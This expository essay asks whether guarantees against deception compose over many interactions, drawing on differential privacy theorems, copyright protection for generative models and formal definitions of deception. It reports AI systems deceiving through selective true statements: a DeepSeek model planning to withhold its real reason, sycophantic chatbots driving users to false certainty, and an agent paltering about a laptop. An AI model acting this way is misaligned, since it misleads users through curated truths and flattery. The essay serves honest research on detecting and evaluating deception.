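# Do guarantees against deception hold across many interactions?

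## What would it mean for a guarantee against deception to compose?

An adviser who says only true things can still leave a client with a false belief. Suppose she talks with the client fifty times over several years about a fund she sells. Before each conversation, she receives two new reports on the fund and accurately describes one of them to him. If one report is favourable and the other is not, she picks the favourable one. The fund is poor and most of the reports are unfavourable, yet the client ends up almost certain that it is good. Someone who checked her fifty statements one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

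Developers, auditors and regulators want some assurance that AI systems do not deceive the many people they advise. A common way to test for this is to check whether a single message is honest. That leaves open whether a series of messages that each meet the standard also meets it as a whole, and whether the person reading them ends up with true beliefs. Computer scientists call this the question of composition. They have an answer for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. That limit weakens at a known rate as analysts reuse the data. For deception, the answer depends a good deal on the definition.

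Lying is the narrowest of the relevant notions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to someone while believing it to be false and intending that the person believe it. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, with or without a false statement, and philosophers disagree about whether the deceiver must intend it. Manipulation is influencing beliefs or choices by covert means or by bypassing a person's reasoning, though it has no agreed definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure.

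A single true statement can deceive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. Language models do something similar, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by such models, lists it as "pragmatic distortion". *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents trade honesty against confidentiality and completing their tasks, records a DeepSeek model planning to give colleagues true arguments for its choice of task while withholding a personal reason. In its reasoning, the model wrote, "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts."

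The adviser's case is harder than Mary's. A judge who knew about the date could object to Mary's sentence on its own, but each of the adviser's fifty statements is a fair account of a real report and moves the client only a little. The fault is in how she chooses among reports, and this becomes visible only over many conversations. Continual nagging, which the Stanford Encyclopedia includes among its examples of manipulative tactics, similarly takes more than one request.

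### The form of a composition theorem

A composition theorem derives a guarantee for a whole series of interactions from the guarantee on each one. Its general form is this:

> If each of *k* interactions satisfies a property at level *e*, then the series of *k* interactions satisfies it at level *f*(*e*, *k*).

The level *e* measures how far one interaction may fall short of perfection, and *f*(*e*, *k*) gives the corresponding level for *k* interactions. If each of a system's answers has at most a 1% chance of containing a false statement, the chance that a series of *k* answers contains at least one is at most *k* times 1%, so *f*(*e*, *k*) = *ke*. After fifty answers the bound is 50%, and after a hundred it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The theorem is still useful, because a developer can work out from it when the guarantee runs out and what level to aim for. To keep fifty answers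 within 1%, she needs a level of 0.02% on each. The simplest composition theorem for differential privacy also adds up the losses of the individual steps, as *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition* (2022) explains.

The series has to be adaptive, meaning that each question or message may depend on what came before. In a conversation, a person's next question depends on the last answer, and the system's next message depends on how the person reacted. A theorem about fifty questions written in advance would not cover a conversation in which one slightly wrong answer leads the user to ask about exactly the matters on which the system is least reliable.

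Privacy researchers include this requirement in the statement of the problem. In the "composition experiment" that *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) describes, the guarantee must hold against an adversary who at each step sees all the earlier outputs before choosing a pair of databases, a query and the mechanism that will answer it. Sometimes this extra freedom doesn't weaken the guarantee. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) derives the same privacy bound for mechanisms that work independently and for mechanisms that take one another's outputs as input. But *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) has to distinguish adaptive from non-adaptive adversaries in its bounds, so one cannot assume that a result for a fixed list will also hold when the adversary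 adapts.

Adaptivity may matter for false beliefs as well. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who talks to a chatbot about a single claim for 100 rounds. In each round, the user voices an opinion, the bot replies with a piece of evidence, and the user updates their belief. They compared two unreliable bots, one that sometimes made up evidence at random and another that, just as often, picked the evidence, true or invented, that best confirmed the opinion the user had just voiced. At every rate of unreliability above zero, the confirming bot drove significantly more users to 99% confidence in the falsehood than the random bot did. Changes in the user's opinion in one round affected which evidence the confirming bot picked in the next, and a test on a fixed list of prompts would miss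 this effect.

### Closure and adequacy

Any proposed definition of honest behaviour faces two tests.

- **Closure:** if every interaction satisfies the definition, the whole series does too, with a loss that one can compute.
- **Adequacy:** if the whole series satisfies the definition, it has not misled the listener.

Closure is a mathematical property of the definition. Adequacy relates the definition to what listeners end up believing, so it requires an account of how they respond to what they hear.

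The most natural candidate, "contains no false statement", is perfectly closed but does not prevent deception. True statements are still true when put together, however many there are, so the loss is zero whether or not the series is adaptive. But the adviser never makes a false statement, and her client is still badly wrong about the fund.

Checks that go beyond literal truth can fail in the same way if they look at one message at a time. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, give the example of a customer who wants a light laptop with a long battery life and a touchscreen. The laptop on offer has none of these, but it has a good processor and costs less than $1,000. The support agent answers a question about portability by saying that the laptop fits easily into backpacks, and one about the touchscreen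 by saying that the panel is vibrant and responsive. Both per-message measures of deception are zero, yet the customer finishes with false beliefs about three of the laptop's five features.

The researchers generated this one illustrative dialogue with an older model (GPT-4o-mini), so it shows that such a thing can happen, but not how often. They also asked 20 people to rate 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. The ratings correlated more strongly with a measure of how far the listener's beliefs had moved from the truth (0.79) than with the share of messages that a judge model had marked as deceptive (0.67). People seem to have something like adequacy in mind when they call a conversation deceptive, although 60 dialogues is a small sample.

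Another of their examples is less clear than it looks. A charity worker's messages again score zero, and the donor ends up falsely believing that the charity has already helped 100 children. But according to the researchers' own record, the donor believed this before the worker's first message, so the worker left an existing error uncorrected. Some definitions of deception include causing a false belief to persist, while others require causing a new one, so the verdict on adequacy here depends on which definition is used.

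A definition can also do well on adequacy and badly on closure. For example, a definition might accept any conversation that raises the listener's confidence in any falsehood by no more than 15 percentage points. A series that met this standard as a whole would not mislead anyone very much. But each of the adviser's fifty conversations meets the standard, and together they far exceed its limit. Adding up the limits for each conversation gives a bound on the total increase, but for a client who starts at 50% confidence, that bound permits complete certainty after four conversations.

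Auditors can instead judge the whole series directly. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, uses a multi-turn transcript as evidence and allows that a misleading commitment may lie in "the relation between turns". *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long interactions, gives the judge of each round the full history of the others. This approach avoids the need for closure, because auditors do not have to infer anything about the whole from its parts. However, the auditor learns only whether one finished transcript was deceptive, whereas a composition theorem would cover conversations that have not happened yet.

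### Turns, months and populations

The *k* interactions can be the turns of one conversation, like the laptop agent's seven replies or the 100 rounds in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. A single transcript then contains everything the system told the listener, and a judge can in principle read all of it.

They can also be all the conversations that one person has with a system over months. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. One case cannot establish what the chatbot caused, but it suggests how quickly such beliefs may form. A check that examines each conversation separately does not account for the conclusions a person brings from earlier ones.

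Finally, the interactions can include those of every user of one system. No single listener hears them all, so "the listener" in the adequacy test has to become a population, and a small rate can mean a large number of people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." Anyone with a theorem for the turns of one conversation must still show that the guarantee composes across conversations, and then say what it means for a million people at once.

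### Updating with odds

We can measure how far a series of messages moves a listener by comparing her prior, the probability she gives a claim before some piece of evidence, with her posterior, the probability she gives it afterwards. Odds are easier to work with than probabilities. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, 80% is odds of 4, and 99% is odds of 99.

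Evidence acts on odds by multiplication. Ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. Statisticians call these probabilities likelihoods; a likelihood, in the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, expresses the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and then:

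> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Turing called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), written during the Second World War. He illustrated it with figures that he admitted were probably wrong. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in their beds, compared with one in four of the men who die of other causes. For a man who died in his bed, the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. The posterior odds are therefore 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

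In the adviser's case, suppose that a report is favourable with probability 60% if the fund is good and 40% if it is poor. A favourable report multiplies the odds that the fund is good by 60/40, or 1.5. A client who starts out 50% confident that the fund is good reaches 60% after one favourable report, 69% after two and 88% after five. An unfavourable report multiplies the odds by 40/60, which cancels one favourable report. This calculation assumes that each report adds new evidence, so a report and two copies of it should count only once.

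Logarithms make long series simpler because, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* notes, they turn the multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, so each favourable report adds 0.176 to the logarithm of the odds and each unfavourable one subtracts 0.176. Taking the client from 50% to 99% means raising the odds from 1 to 99, and the logarithm of 99 is just under 2. Dividing 2 by 0.176 gives a little over 11, so a surplus of twelve favourable reports takes the client beyond 99%.

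The adviser can supply that surplus without saying anything false. The fund is poor, so each report has a 60% chance of being unfavourable, and both reports in a pair are unfavourable 36% of the time. In the other 64% of conversations, she has a favourable report to mention. Over fifty conversations, the client hears an average of 32 favourable reports and 18 unfavourable ones, a surplus of 14. This raises the odds that the fund is good by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 14, about 292, and leaves him more than 99% sure that it is. If she had tossed a coin to decide which report to mention, he would have heard about 20 favourable reports and 30 unfavourable ones, and his confidence would have dropped below 2%.

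Chandra and colleagues used these same probabilities, 60% and 40%, with two pieces of evidence per round, in a version of their simulation where the chatbot could report only true facts and had no product to sell. In some share of the rounds, the bot chose the true fact that best supported what the user had just said, and in the rest it chose at random. Restricting the bot to the truth made false certainty rarer, but the proportion of users who reached 99% confidence in the falsehood still rose with the share of confirming rounds. The increase was already significant when only one round in ten was confirming. The simulated users were ideal reasoners who took the bot to be impartial, so the result shows how evidence adds up for them and doesn't measure how often real people go wrong.

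The client's arithmetic is also correct, but he is wrong to use a factor of 1.5, which applies to a report picked at random. This adviser mentions a favourable report whenever she has one, which happens 84% of the time if the fund is good and 64% of the time if it is poor, so hearing one from her should multiply the odds that the fund is good by only about 1.3. She mentions an unfavourable report only when she has no favourable one, so hearing one should cut the odds by more than half.

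## Why do privacy guarantees compose, and why did similar guarantees fail?

The client became nearly certain about the fund because likelihood ratios multiply. Differential privacy composes for the same reason. Each time someone uses a database, it limits the likelihood ratio for the claim that the database contains a particular person's data. The ratios multiply over repeated uses, so the combined ratio can't exceed the product of the limits.

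The danger also builds up over time. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who pays for the staff's health care and regularly receives a count of how many employees are getting prenatal care. No single count identifies anyone, but if the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant. Adding random noise to every count prevents this, because the difference between two counts is then too noisy to reveal anything about one person.

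Let D be a database that includes a certain person's data, and D′ the same database without it. Privacy researchers call two such databases neighbours. A mechanism M is a procedure, usually with some random noise in it, that turns a database into an output. It is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every possible output *y*,

> Pr[M(D) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = y]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so her data can make an output at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who begins with even odds that she is in the database can be at most 52.5% sure of it after seeing the output.

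The privacy loss of an output is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. It is positive when the output is more likely with D than with D′, and negative when it is less likely. Under the definition, it lies between −ε and ε.

### Adding up the losses

Suppose that analysts run *k* mechanisms on the same database, each with its own independent noise, and get a list of *k* outputs. The probability of the whole list is the product of the separate probabilities, whichever of the two databases the analysts used. The ratio for the list is therefore the product of *k* separate ratios, and each of these is at most e^ε:

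> Pr[list from D] / Pr[list from D′] ≤ e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

Measured in logarithms, *k* losses of at most ε add up to at most *k*ε. The same argument gives the lower limit of −*k*ε, so the series is *k*ε-differentially private. This is the basic composition theorem. According to Steinke, a form of it appears in the 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith that introduced differential privacy.

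No better bound is possible for this definition. Steinke shows this with *k* noisy counts that all go up by one when a certain person joins the database. For some lists of outputs, the loss is exactly *k*ε. Such a list occurs only if the noise in every count is positive, which for 100 counts has a probability of about 1 in 10^30. A bound that excluded such rare events could be much lower.

A relaxed definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, permits this. It requires that, for every set S of outputs, the probability that M(D) falls in S is at most e^ε times the probability that M(D′) does, plus δ. δ is roughly the probability that the privacy loss exceeds its limit, so designers choose a tiny value, such as one in a million.

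A simple mechanism shows how much this helps. An analyst asks whether a certain person is in the database, and the mechanism gives the true answer with probability 52.5% and the false one with probability 47.5%. A true answer adds 0.1 to the loss (the logarithm of 52.5/47.5), and a false answer subtracts 0.1, so the average loss per answer is 0.005, a twentieth of the maximum. Over 100 answers, the total averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The total reaches its maximum of 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^28.

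Other mechanisms behave similarly. Steinke proves that if the loss never exceeds ε in either direction, its average is at most ε²/2. This is because the probabilities of all the outputs must add up to 1 for both databases, so if some outputs are likelier under D, others must be less likely. The sum of the average losses grows in proportion to *k*, but each one is small. The random variation around the average partly cancels out, so it grows only with the square root of *k*.

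Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this observation into the advanced composition theorem in 2010. For *k* mechanisms that are each ε-differentially private, their bound on the total is

> kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

The first term allows for the average loss and the second for the variation. With ε = 0.1, *k* = 100 and δ equal to one in a million, the first term is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105, or 1.05, and the second is 0.1 × √(200 × 13.82), or 5.26. The total is about 6.3, compared with 10 from the basic theorem. Steinke proves a version in which the first term is *k*ε²/2, which is 0.5 here, so the total falls to 5.8. With the same ε and δ, the bounds for other values of *k* are as follows.

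| Analyses (*k*) | Basic theorem | 2010 formula | Steinke's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 | 103 |

For a short series, the basic theorem gives the lower figure, and a designer may use whichever is lower. In a very long series, the average loss grows as large as the variation, and at 10,000 analyses it accounts for about half of the 103.

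In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved exactly how far privacy can degrade over *k* queries. They also constructed mechanisms that reach this limit, so nobody can improve on the bound without knowing more about the mechanisms than their ε and δ. For ε-differentially private mechanisms, the worst case is the noisy yes-or-no answer described above. In the example with 100 queries, the bound gives a total of about 4.8.

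The worst case is a list of mechanisms that ignore one another's outputs. Across the whole class of private mechanisms, an adaptive adversary can therefore do no more damage than one who fixes every query in advance. The result mentioned earlier, in which adaptivity increases the privacy loss, concerns exponential mechanisms, a narrower class.

Even an ε of 4.8 is a weak guarantee. It allows the odds to change by a factor of about 120, enough to take an observer from 50% to over 99% confidence. But the theorems let a designer plan ahead. If she wants 100 analyses to stay within a total ε of 1, the basic theorem allows each an ε of 0.01. Steinke's version allows nearly 0.019, so she needs only about half as much noise.

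### What the proof depends on

Multiplying the ratios makes sense only because they all compare the same two possibilities. In the composition experiment in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, the adversary may choose a new pair of databases at every step, but a single hidden bit determines whether all the answers come from the databases with the person in them or from the ones without. If the first ratio compared databases with and without Alice, and the second compared databases with and without Bob, their product would not limit what an observer can learn about either of them.

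The proof also holds when analysts choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The answers are then no longer independent, so the probability of the whole list is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each of these probabilities still changes by at most a factor of e^ε between the two databases, provided that each mechanism satisfies its privacy limit whatever the earlier answers were. For two mechanisms, Steinke requires the second to be private for every fixed value of the first one's output.

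The composition experiment requires independent randomness at each access because reusing noise can break privacy. Suppose a system publishes a random number, then publishes a count with the same number added to it. The random number doesn't depend on anyone's data, and the noisy count is private on its own, but anyone who subtracts the random number from the noisy count gets the exact count.

The definition doesn't depend on who sees the outputs, so the limit holds for an observer who already knows everyone else's data, and for one who has collected the outputs of several organisations. Steinke points out that organisations with data on the same people therefore don't need to coordinate their releases, and their privacy losses still add up in the usual way.

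Finally, differential privacy still holds after further processing of the output, which researchers call post-processing. For any function *f* of an output *y*, *f*(*y*) lands in a set S exactly when *y* is one of the outputs that *f* sends into S, and the definition already limits the probability of that event. An analyst can therefore study one private release for years without adding to the privacy loss.

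An observer's own reasoning is also a kind of post-processing. If he reasons badly, he may reach a false conclusion about someone, but he would reach it almost as often if her data had not been included. Differential privacy limits how much his conclusion depends on her data, but it does not ensure that the conclusion is true.

### Two earlier failures

Before differential privacy, database publishers tried to protect people by restricting the form of each release. Under *k*-anonymity, which Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002, every record in a published table must have the same identifying details, such as age and postcode, as at least *k* − 1 other records. Here *k* is the minimum group size, not the number of interactions.

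Suppose two hospitals each publish a table with groups of four. A colleague knows that a 34-year-old woman from a certain district was a patient at both. In the first table, four records match her, with diagnoses of asthma, flu, diabetes and hepatitis. In the second, four records also match her, with diagnoses of hepatitis, migraine, anaemia and a fracture. Only hepatitis appears in both, so the colleague learns her diagnosis even though each table meets the definition. Sweeney herself described attacks that link several releases.

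No composition theorem could give a useful limit here. *k*-anonymity doesn't compare the table with the one the hospital would have published without her data, so there is no ratio to multiply. It only requires groups of a minimum size, which doesn't limit what a second table can add.

Zero-knowledge proofs had a different problem, which cryptographers repaired. In these proofs, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and conveys nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced the idea in the 1980s, made "nothing else" precise by requiring that the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the exchange without the prover's help. Their first definition assumed that the verifier starts with only the statement, but in a second run the verifier also has a record of the first run.

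Goldreich and Krawczyk used this gap to construct a protocol that conveys nothing the first time the parties run it but gives away a secret the second time. Roughly, the prover gives a password to any verifier who doesn't have it, and the secret to any verifier who does. The password looks like a random string, so a verifier could imitate the first run by making one up. In the second run, he presents the real password and learns the secret.

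The repaired definition gives the verifier an auxiliary input, meaning any information he might already hold, and requires an imitation for every auxiliary input. The record of an earlier run is one such input, so proofs that meet this definition remain safe when run one after another. Running several at the same time can still break the guarantee.

### Near access-freeness

A more recent guarantee had the ratio that *k*-anonymity lacks but still failed over many queries. The guarantee, from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), was meant to stop a generative model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. In American law, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar, so two poets who independently write the same poem do not infringe each other's copyright.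 The guarantee therefore compares the model with a "safe" model trained without access to the work in question.

Their definition, near access-freeness, applies to one prompt at a time. For every prompt *x*, every copyrighted work and every output *y*, it requires that

> Pr[model outputs y on x] ≤ 2^b × Pr[safe model outputs y on x]

The number *b* is a limit in bits. (The papers use *k*, which here already stands for the number of interactions.) Suppose the safe model would produce something similar to the work by accident with probability 2^−100. If *b* is 10, the actual model does so with probability at most 2^−90, which is still negligible.

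One of their constructions splits the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every work, at least one of the two models was trained without it. The final model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these up to total 1.

For example, suppose that half of the time each model recites a memorised text that the other never produces, and that the two models otherwise behave identically. The lower of the two models' probabilities is zero for both texts, so the final model produces neither. It produces everything else twice as often as either model does, so *b* is 1.

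Near access-freeness closely resembles differential privacy, since both definitions remove one item from the data and limit a ratio of probabilities. But differentially private training limits what the model can retain about an item, whereas near access-freeness limits only the answer to each prompt. Vyas and colleagues noted that a model could hold its entire training set in its weights without infringing copyright, as long as it never produced outputs similar to the protected works. They also argued that a leak of a few bits is unlikely to infringe, since copyright does not cover very short phrases.

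*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that such leaks can add up to the whole training set. The proof constructs a model that treats each prompt as a position in its training data. For *b* = 10, the model replies to the prompt "1" with the first ten bits of the data, to "11" with the next ten, and so on. The safe model replies to every prompt with ten coin flips, which produce any given ten-bit string with probability 2^−10. The leaky model produces the right string with certainty, which is 2^10 times as likely and the most the limit allows. A user who sends 1,000 prompts recovers 10,000 bits of the data verbatim, or about 200 words of plain text.

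A smaller limit only slows this down. If *b* is 0.1, the model can reply to each prompt with a single bit that is correct about 53.6% of the time. If the user asks for the same bit about 5,400 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls below one in a million. Cohen shows that for any positive limit, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/*b*.

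The theorem establishes that the definition of near access-freeness alone cannot rule out complete copying. It does not imply that every near access-free model would leak, because it concerns a model built to do so. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. The proof also uses a safe model that outputs pure noise, which is unrealistic, although Cohen says the proof can be adapted to more realistic safe models.

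Cohen describes this as a failure to compose, but the ratios still multiply. With a fixed safe model, *n* prompts at *b* bits each have a combined limit of *nb* bits. Near access-freeness therefore satisfies closure, with a computable loss. But the loss grows with every prompt, and the definition doesn't limit the number of prompts. After 1,000 prompts at ten bits each, the combined limit allows the model to reproduce a 10,000-bit work with certainty, and Cohen's model does so.

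Differential privacy's guarantee would run out in the same way if a system used a new ε for every prompt. Private training avoids this by using ε once, when the provider trains the model. Everything users do with the finished model is post-processing, so the same ε bounds the privacy loss whether they send one prompt or a thousand.

Experiments also provide some evidence that repeated prompting helps an attacker. Cohen reports an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator, in which the attacker sends the same prompt many times and keeps the image closest to a target work. When the prompt was the work's original caption, this raised the rate of infringement from 0.40% to 13.64%. With optimised prompts, the rate rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. The experiments used a different algorithm from the one Vyas and colleagues had analysed, so Cohen treats the results as good evidence against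 Vyas and colleagues' algorithm but not as proof.

A single prompt can also be enough to extract a protected work. Copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas. Cohen considers a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches that description. In the two-model construction, the model trained on the work then gives it a probability of one and every other output zero. The other model gives the work a tiny positive probability. The lower of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every output except the work, so after rescaling, the final model always returns the work.

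This doesn't contradict the original theorem, because in this construction the value of *b* varies from prompt to prompt, and for these prompts it is too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. But a user can get a book's text knowing only what the book is about. Vyas and colleagues had expected accidental copying to be very unlikely in many realistic cases. They had discussed a prompt that contains the protected text itself, whereas a description of a book's ideas contains none of its text.

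### Clean-room protection

Cohen's replacement definition covers everything a user does with a model. It treats the user as a procedure that starts with some auxiliary information, sends the model any number of prompts, and produces a work. As in the repaired definition of zero-knowledge, the auxiliary information can be anything, including the ideas of a protected book or a copy of the book. The guarantee concerns the probability that the final work is substantially similar to a copyrighted one.

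No such guarantee could hold for every user, because some will paste a protected text into the prompt or type it out themselves. Cohen therefore limits it to users who are not themselves to blame. The test borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what it must do, without seeing the original. In the test's imaginary setting, the same user has a model trained on data without a certain work or anything derived from it. The user is blameless at level β if, for every copyrighted work, the chance of copying that work in this setting is at most β. A training method gives clean-room protection at level κ if every such user's chance of copying in the real setting is at most κ.

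Differentially private training achieves this if each copyrighted work has contributed to at most one item in the training data. Cohen calls such a dataset golden. Removing a work then removes at most one item, so the real and imaginary datasets are neighbours. The user's whole series of prompts, together with the final product, is post-processing of the trained model. The probability of copying that work is therefore at most e^ε times what it would have been in the clean room, plus δ. Adding this up over the *N* copyrighted works behind the dataset gives

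> κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

If a passage appeared in 50 items, removing it would change all 50, and the exponent in the bound would rise from ε to 50ε, so the dataset has to be golden. Ordinary deduplication is not enough, because a parody and its original may share protected material without looking like duplicates.

Because of the factor *N*, the guarantee requires a very small β. Cohen imagines a writer of a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying, and a novelist who accepts only one in a billion. With ε = 5, *N* = 200,000 and δ = 0, the formula requires β to be about 3 × 10^−9 for the toast and 3 × 10^−17 for the novel. (The paper's own figures, 10^−6 and 10^−15, are less strict than its theorem requires.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between 10^−6 and 10^−9, which might be enough for the toast but not for the novel.

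A smaller dataset lowers the risk of copying. With 20,000 works and ε = 1, the risk for a user at 10^−9 is about 1 in 18,000. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, which might be enough to fine-tune an existing model, is expensive but feasible. Cohen considers a golden dataset large enough to train a foundation model from scratch hopeless.

Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen writes "I don't have a good answer" about why people should be able to avoid the influence of works they have already seen. Cohen therefore proposes to settle liability based on the training data. The provider would pay for an infringement if the copied work appeared in the data too often, which experts could establish without reconstructing what the user had done.

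## Which definitions of deception and manipulation can be tested for composition?

Cohen repaired near access-freeness by applying the guarantee to everything a user does with a model, instead of to one answer at a time. Definitions of deception and manipulation also differ in what they apply to, which can be a single statement, a speaker's plan, a change in the listener's beliefs, a whole dialogue or a years-long business relationship. What a definition applies to largely determines whether it passes the tests of closure and adequacy.

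### Statements

A rule against false statements passes closure but fails adequacy, as the adviser showed. So does a rule against lying, since a series of statements contains a lie only if one of them is a lie.

Auditors often measure falsehoods as a rate. The "falsehood count" that Abdulhai and colleagues use is the share of a speaker's utterances that a judge model marks as false. A limit on this rate composes, because if at most 2% of the utterances in every conversation are false, then at most 2% of all utterances are false. But the number of falsehoods still grows with the number of utterances. At a 2% rate, someone who reads 50 utterances reads one falsehood on average, and someone who reads 5,000 reads 100.

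A standard for statements can also cover what they imply. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, describes a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under a plan, knowing that everyone will. A ban on false implications would rule out this statement, but it would not stop the adviser, because no single report of hers implies anything false about the fund.

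Evans and colleagues, whose 2021 proposal Tarsney discusses, wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They suggested that a user could ask such a system, "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" The adviser's client could ask her a similar question about all hundred reports, and if she is truthful she has to answer yes. That answer would protect him because it is about the whole series, whereas the fifty true statements about the fund did not.

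Tarsney doubts that this is enough. People who receive advertisements and political messages usually can't ask questions, and some users who can won't think to. A capable system might also discourage users from asking by building trust, or give a misleading answer that contains no outright falsehood. Over a long series of interactions, the system also can't answer unless it has a record of what it told the user months ago.

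### Intentions

A formal definition from 2023 by Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors treats deception as intentional. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if

1. the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision,
2. the listener falsely believes the claim, and
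3. the speaker does not believe it.

All three depend only on behaviour. A listener believes a claim if he acts as though he had observed it was true, and would have acted differently if he had observed it was false. A speaker intends an outcome if she would be just as content to act differently if that outcome were certain to happen anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. An army is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise, and only its commander knows which. The commander defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The commander gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits the army's strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The commander's best policy is to always defend, and the enemy's is to attack only if the army retreats. So when the army is weak, the enemy doesn't attack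 because it falsely believes the army is strong. The commander intended this, because a commander with a weak army would retreat if the enemy were certain not to attack either way.

A game with one move has only one choice to examine, but the adviser made fifty. Suppose her client decides after the last conversation and buys only if he is more than 95% sure that the fund is good. He needs a surplus of eight favourable reports, and on average he hears a surplus of 14. If she had mentioned an unfavourable report instead of a favourable one in any single conversation, the surplus would have been 12, and he would still have bought. She would have had to do this in four conversations to change his decision.

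None of the adviser's fifty choices, taken alone, intentionally caused the purchase. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a spy who signals to enemy submarines to send them into a minefield. If the signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. Likewise, in an average series, the purchase would have happened whatever the adviser did at any single choice. The definition therefore fails closure when applied one choice at a time.

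The definition gives a better answer when applied to her policy, the rule that fixes what she would say in each possible situation. If she had chosen the reports by tossing a coin, the client would not have bought. If he had been certain to buy anyway, tossing a coin would have suited her just as well. Under the definition, she therefore intentionally caused the purchase through her policy. Ward and colleagues allow this reading, since the single decision their definition covers may be the choice of an entire policy. They leave situations with several separate decisions to future work.

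Checking a policy is much harder than checking a message. Sahbane and colleagues use an algorithm that searches every possible situation for one in which the speaker deceives. Their games have only a few situations each, but the adviser sees a hundred reports, each favourable or unfavourable, which gives 2^100 possible situations, or about 10^30. Sahbane and colleagues accept that an exhaustive check may become intractable, and suggest testing a random sample instead. A sample could miss a policy that deceives only in rare circumstances.

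They also compared two ways of training a speaker not to deceive. One removes the speaker's influence on the listener during training, so the speaker gains nothing by misleading him. This should compose easily, since a speaker who gains nothing from influence in any round gains nothing over all of them. But the speaker learned nothing when trained this way in a second game, where it could earn points only by influencing the listener's guess at a number, usually towards the right answer and occasionally towards a wrong one. The other method, called shielding, accepts a new policy only if it passes the deception check. It produced the best honest policy in both games. Shielding checks the whole policy rather than individual decisions, as the adviser's case requires, but both games had only one time-step.

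*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a study of deception between agents in repeated games, defines a deceptive policy as one by which the deceiver knowingly gives the victim false beliefs over a set of trials. Such a definition covers repeated interactions but assumes that a single policy governs all of them. There may be no such policy when a company replaces its model every few months or a user consults several systems. The user could then gradually form false beliefs even though none of the systems intended to deceive.

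A speaker can also mislead as a side effect of pursuing something else. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob knew this would happen but did not intend it, since he would have burned the garage even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. A chatbot that confirms false opinions to win good ratings resembles Bob. It may still count as deceptive under the 2023 definition, because the first condition concerns the listener's decision, not his belief. If the user gives a good rating because he believes the claim, the chatbot intends that decision and the user holds a false belief. The only remaining condition is that the chatbot does not share the belief.

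### Manipulation

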